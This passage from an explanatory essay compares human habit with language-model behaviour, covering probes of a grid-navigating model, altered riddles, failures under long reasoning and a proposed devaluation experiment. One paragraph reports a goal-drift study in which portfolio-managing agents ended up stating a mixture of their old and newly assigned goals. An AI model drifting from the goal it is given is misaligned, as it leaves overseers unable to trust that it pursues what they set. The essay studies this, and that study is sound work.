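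In a third task, two routes were equally short, and one of them passed a key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. This is weaker evidence of habit, because going past the key didn't make the route longer and so wasn't a mistake.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. One probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares and located the model and the goal with an average error of less than two squares. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the imprecise map the probe recovered.

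If the model uses the map to choose its moves, many of its mistakes came from wrong information rather than a lack of purpose. But some of the matches must be luck. The match rate was 88 per cent in grids with few walls, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal and a wrong move can easily fit a map that is slightly off. In mazes, where usually only one direction is right, it was 37 per cent.

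Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves. It got the next move right 42 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66 per cent afterwards. That improvement isn't surprising, since the written reasoning may already name the move. Before the reasoning, the probe also predicted the next five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent by guessing. The model therefore had some information about its route before it wrote anything, though not much that the probe could read.

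When researchers changed the Sokoban network's internal plan, the network tended to follow the new one. Arghal and colleagues, however, could affect their model's moves only by altering every layer at once, so they can't yet say that the model uses the particular information the probes found.

The mirrored grids are good evidence that this model moves according to where the goal is, but they don't show what it would do if reaching the goal became worthless. We also can't learn much from these experiments, or the ones with blocks, about habit in the sense of acting with little attention, because the models could write out their reasoning before every action.

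### Familiar answers to altered problems

Ach had to train people in a habit before he could tell them to act against it. Researchers who test language models can skip this step, because the training text already contains thousands of well-known problems with their answers. They only have to change a detail of a problem so that the well-known answer is wrong.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 30 riddles and on altered versions that had plain answers. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves three days later on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 85 per cent of the real riddles correctly but only 51 per cent of the altered ones. Nine in ten of their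 mistakes on the altered versions were clever answers where a plain one was enough.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model knew a riddle well by this test, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. This fits Ach's finding that the more often people read a pair of syllables, the harder it was to resist the practised answer. However, nobody knows how often each riddle appeared in a model's training data.

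A hundred people did the reverse, scoring 50 per cent on the real riddles and 80 per cent on the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people choose their way of reasoning more flexibly than the models do. But the comparison is unfair, because the researchers left out cases where someone already knew the riddle, so these people had no practised answer to resist. A better comparison would be with people who know the riddles by heart. Stroop's students couldn't stop printed words from slowing them down, which suggests that such people would make some of the same mistakes.

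The clever answers can also be defended, because nearly every text that looks like this one is a riddle, and people often read "How is this possible?" as a cue to look for a trick. But Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly switched to plain answers when given the same wording, so the wording didn't rule out a plain answer.

*BrainBench* (2026) describes similar failures with everyday problems. For example, walking to a nearby place is usually sensible, but not if the place is a car wash and the car needs washing. Models averaged 40 per cent on questions with a hidden physical requirement like this. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports drops in performance of more than 60 per cent when one condition changed in simple Chinese school problems, though the models it tested are now old.

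*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One model answered "Yes" to every version of the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. It did so even when the researchers had swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No". Its answer seems to have depended on how the question looked rather than on what "Yes" meant.

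These errors are slips, like those of people who kept following an old sushi recipe after deciding to add an ingredient. They show that a model can have what it needs for the right answer, as with the car wash, and still give the usual one. They don't show habit in the outcome sense, because a right answer was still worth as much and only the way to get one had changed.

### Does written reasoning count as deliberation?

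Hardwick's volunteers gave the old response when they had to answer early and the new one when they had more time. The models in the riddle experiment answered without extended reasoning, so perhaps they answered too early. Many models can now write hundreds or thousands of words of reasoning before they reply. If this reasoning works like extra time, it should stop them from giving the familiar answer.

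Language models' behaviour sometimes follows a goal. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines how models interpret "some". When told that some of the guests left, most people assume that others stayed, although the sentence is strictly true even if everyone left. In the OLMo-3 family of models, written reasoning made the assumption that others stayed much less common, by 32 percentage points at one stage of training.

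After the final stage of training, written reasoning made a difference of less than 3 points, because by then the models' immediate answers had moved towards the strict reading too. This is a little like practice making a deliberate action automatic, since the models now gave immediately an answer that had once needed reasoning. The shift didn't happen in every model family. One Qwen model learned from another model's written reasoning, and its immediate answers moved the other way, from 41 to 86 per cent usual readings.

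Reasoning also helps with arithmetic that breaks a familiar rule, such as adding 6 and 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that models tend to work through such problems without checking. When the researchers made them begin with a word such as "Okay", which usually introduces a more hesitant style, their scores rose by up to 60 per cent. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning gave no advantage on easy puzzles but a clear one on moderately hard puzzles. The models of that time failed the hardest puzzles with or without reasoning.

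The best evidence on the other side comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle was Fibonacci's rabbit problem, but with a pair that was permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning answered that there would always be two rabbits, while a model with it treated the infertility as temporary and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence.

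Extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the altered puzzles from 68 to 37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73 to 53. But it made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, and one reasoning model did better than the model it was paired with. Jang and colleagues also told the models to reason step by step in both conditions, so they were comparing long reasoning with shorter reasoning, not with none.

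The models made mistakes even when they had recognised the change. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, it recognised the altered conditions in 96 per cent of the puzzles, according to another model that judged the opening paragraphs of each answer. Shiffrin and Schneider's volunteers also did badly even though they knew that the letters to look for had changed. In the mathematics problems, when models went wrong, their reasoning grew more like the solution to the original problem as it went on.

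When Jang and colleagues then cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short, its score on altered problems from a mathematics competition rose from 30 to 51 per cent, but its score on the original problems fell from 73 to 29 per cent. The long reasoning that helped the model find hard solutions also led it to use those solutions on altered problems that no longer needed them.

Some of these errors may have been attempts to help by correcting an apparent misprint. A person who read about permanently infertile rabbits in a well-known breeding puzzle might also suspect one. When the researchers added hints to take the altered mathematics problems literally, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 30 per cent to between 36 and 43 per cent, up to about its level without extended reasoning. Suspected misprints could therefore explain a good part of the loss with extended reasoning, though the number of problems was small.

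*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) classifies errors that models make only when they reason at length, often by reading too much into a question. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or want, and found that longer reasoning went with more failures. Harder questions may prompt longer reasoning, but that less easily explains why limiting the reasoning also helped. The models often started from one of the offered answers and worked backwards to justify it. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reach their own answer before choosing among the options.

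James thought that reasonable decisions usually end with recognising a familiar kind of case, which means that reasoning can go wrong if the case is misidentified. The model that wrote about the rabbits went through something that looks like deliberation, but it mistook the problem for Fibonacci's puzzle and handled it in the usual way. Writing more gave it more chances to make that mistake.

How much models reason also seems to depend partly on habit. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* reports that they hesitate too much on simple factual questions, where they do better when they begin with "To", and too little on the unfamiliar arithmetic.

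Written reasoning functions as deliberation when it lets a new consideration change the answer, as it did with "some". Even long reasoning does not function this way when the model works backwards from an answer it already has. One could test which is happening by changing a single step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

### A devaluation experiment for language models

None of these experiments removed the value of something a model had learned to work for. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, comes closer to doing so. Its agents manage an imaginary share portfolio, and their goal changes partway through, for example between making profits and reducing emissions. When the goal they stated at the end had drifted from the one they were supposed to have, it was nearly always a mixture of the two goals. This could be a trace of the earlier goal, but it is only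 what the agents reported, and both goals came from instructions, not from long practice.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a proper devaluation experiment to compare the two explanations of what Gillan found in patients with OCD: weak goal-directed control and excess habit. They haven't carried it out, and there doesn't seem to be a published devaluation test on a language model yet, though one may exist.

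The experiment starts with two identical copies of a language model. Both earn rewards for giving the right response to each cue, but one trains briefly and the other at length. For example, answering "left" to a blue light earns apples, and answering "right" to a green light earns coins. The experimenter then makes the apples worthless, either by telling both copies so or by setting the reward for apples to zero in a separate phase without telling them. Finally, the experimenter presents the lights again, and the copies respond without feedback.

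The experimenter also checks whether the model knows which response earns which outcome. In a last step, the experimenter silences the pathway in the network that leads directly from the cue to the response, and looks at whether the model now stops answering "left". The two explanations make different predictions about a model that keeps responding for the apples:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
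|---|---|---|
| When the model ignores the loss of value | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Its knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Poor | Intact |
| After silencing the pathway from cue to response | It still ignores the loss | It takes the loss into account |

Miller's theory that habits grow by mere repetition makes the same predictions as excess habit, so this experiment wouldn't distinguish the two. The results could also be mixed. If a model failed to respond to the loss only after long training, but had also learned little about the outcomes, neither explanation would fit.

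Even a perfect match in the first two rows might come from reading, since the training text includes the claim that long practice produces habits. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a control they call a told copy, which is the same model before its training with the lights. It receives the training examples, or a description of the training history, as text and then takes the same test. If it also keeps answering "left", reading about the training was enough to produce the behaviour, and the experiment gives no reason to think that practice did anything more.

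If the copy given the description stops answering "left" while the trained copy continues, the training has had an effect that the description couldn't. But the researchers must first show that the copy given the description can use a similar one in another task, because a small model may be unable to make use of a long text.

They would also ask models from other developers to predict the behaviour in advance, as they did with the anxiety questionnaire. If those models predict the pattern for excess habit, finding that pattern would be weak evidence. Silencing a pathway is more informative because the text the model reads stays the same, so any change in its response must come from the change in the network.

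But silencing works only if the network has a separate pathway to silence. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still pressed, and their pressing depended on the value of the food, so at least part of habit could be removed by itself. A trained language model may have no such division, and the same weights may carry both the link from blue light to "left" and the knowledge that "left" earns apples. Schulz and Scheuber accept that the silencing test would then be impossible. In that case, only results that the other models had failed to predict could count.

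Even with a separate pathway, a model might stop answering "left" because silencing had damaged it in general. The experimenter could check this with the green light, since coins have kept their value. If the model stopped answering "left" but still answered "right", it would be taking account of what the outcomes are worth. If it stopped giving both answers, it might just be damaged. The experimenter would also have to confirm that the apples had lost their value for the model, for instance by letting it choose freely between apples and coins. Tests on people had this problem when participants could still save their snacks for later.

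### Agents with a habit system built in

Some researchers have built the division themselves. In September 2026, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, described characters for a simulated three-dimensional world that act partly from habit. One component matches what is happening around the character to a list of habits. Another uses a language model to suggest actions and imagine how well each would serve the current goal. A third component gives each action a score and picks the highest:

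score = g × value for the goal + (1 − g) × strength of the habit

Here g is the weight on goals, and it falls when the character is stressed, tired or mentally overloaded. Suppose a habitual action has a value of 0.2 and a habit strength of 0.8, while a better action has a value of 0.9 and a habit strength of 0. When g is 0.6, the habitual action scores 0.44 and the better action scores 0.54, so the character takes the better action. If stress lowers g to 0.3, the scores become 0.62 and 0.27, and the character takes the habitual action instead.

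Bao and colleagues gave their characters separate systems for habits and goals, which made them behave more like people, according to the researchers' evaluations, which included studies with 94 participants. This is not evidence that training produces two such systems, because the researchers built them in and the characters never learn their habits by practice. A language model chooses habits to suit each character from a list of 571 that the researchers compiled from studies of people. The system that pursues goals is also a language model, so it may have habitual answers of its own that are not on the list.

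Such characters could still help check a devaluation test. Because their habits are in a separate component, an experimenter can switch them off and know what should happen. A test that failed to find habits in these characters couldn't be trusted to find them in an ordinary language model. But since the characters don't acquire habits by practice, they can't show whether long training turns a goal-directed action into a habit.
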